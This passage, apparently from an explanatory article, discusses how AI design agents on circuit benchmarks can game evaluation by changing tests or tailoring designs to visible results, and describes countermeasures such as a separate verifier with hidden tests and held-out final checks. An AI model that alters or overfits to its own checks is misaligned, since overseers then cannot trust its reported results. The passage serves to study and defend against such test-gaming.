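The researchers responded with stricter legality checks and a separate verifier. The verifier now receives only the finished circuit and has protected copies of the component models and tests, and the agent doesn't see the hidden results while it works. This should stop an agent from changing the test, but it doesn't help with a property that the hidden tests also omit. The benchmark also covers only the circuit diagram, so it excludes the layout effects behind the factor of ten in the 152-year estimate.

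In digital circuit design, an agent that sees every test result can tailor its design to those tests, and *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) finds that existing benchmarks generally can't detect this. It proposes giving agents useful feedback during the work but reserving some tests, reference models or simulator settings for the final score. For an analog circuit, these could be new temperatures, loads and manufacturing samples, or an analysis that the search didn't use.

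Final checks of this kind take little computing time compared with testing every candidate. Ten finalists, each with 300 samples at 8 corners, would take 1,000 machines only 24 minutes at McConaghy and Gielen's rate of one minute per simulation, or four hours with layout effects. If all ten fail, the designer has to change the score or the search space, because rerunning the search until something passes would gradually make the final check part of the selection.
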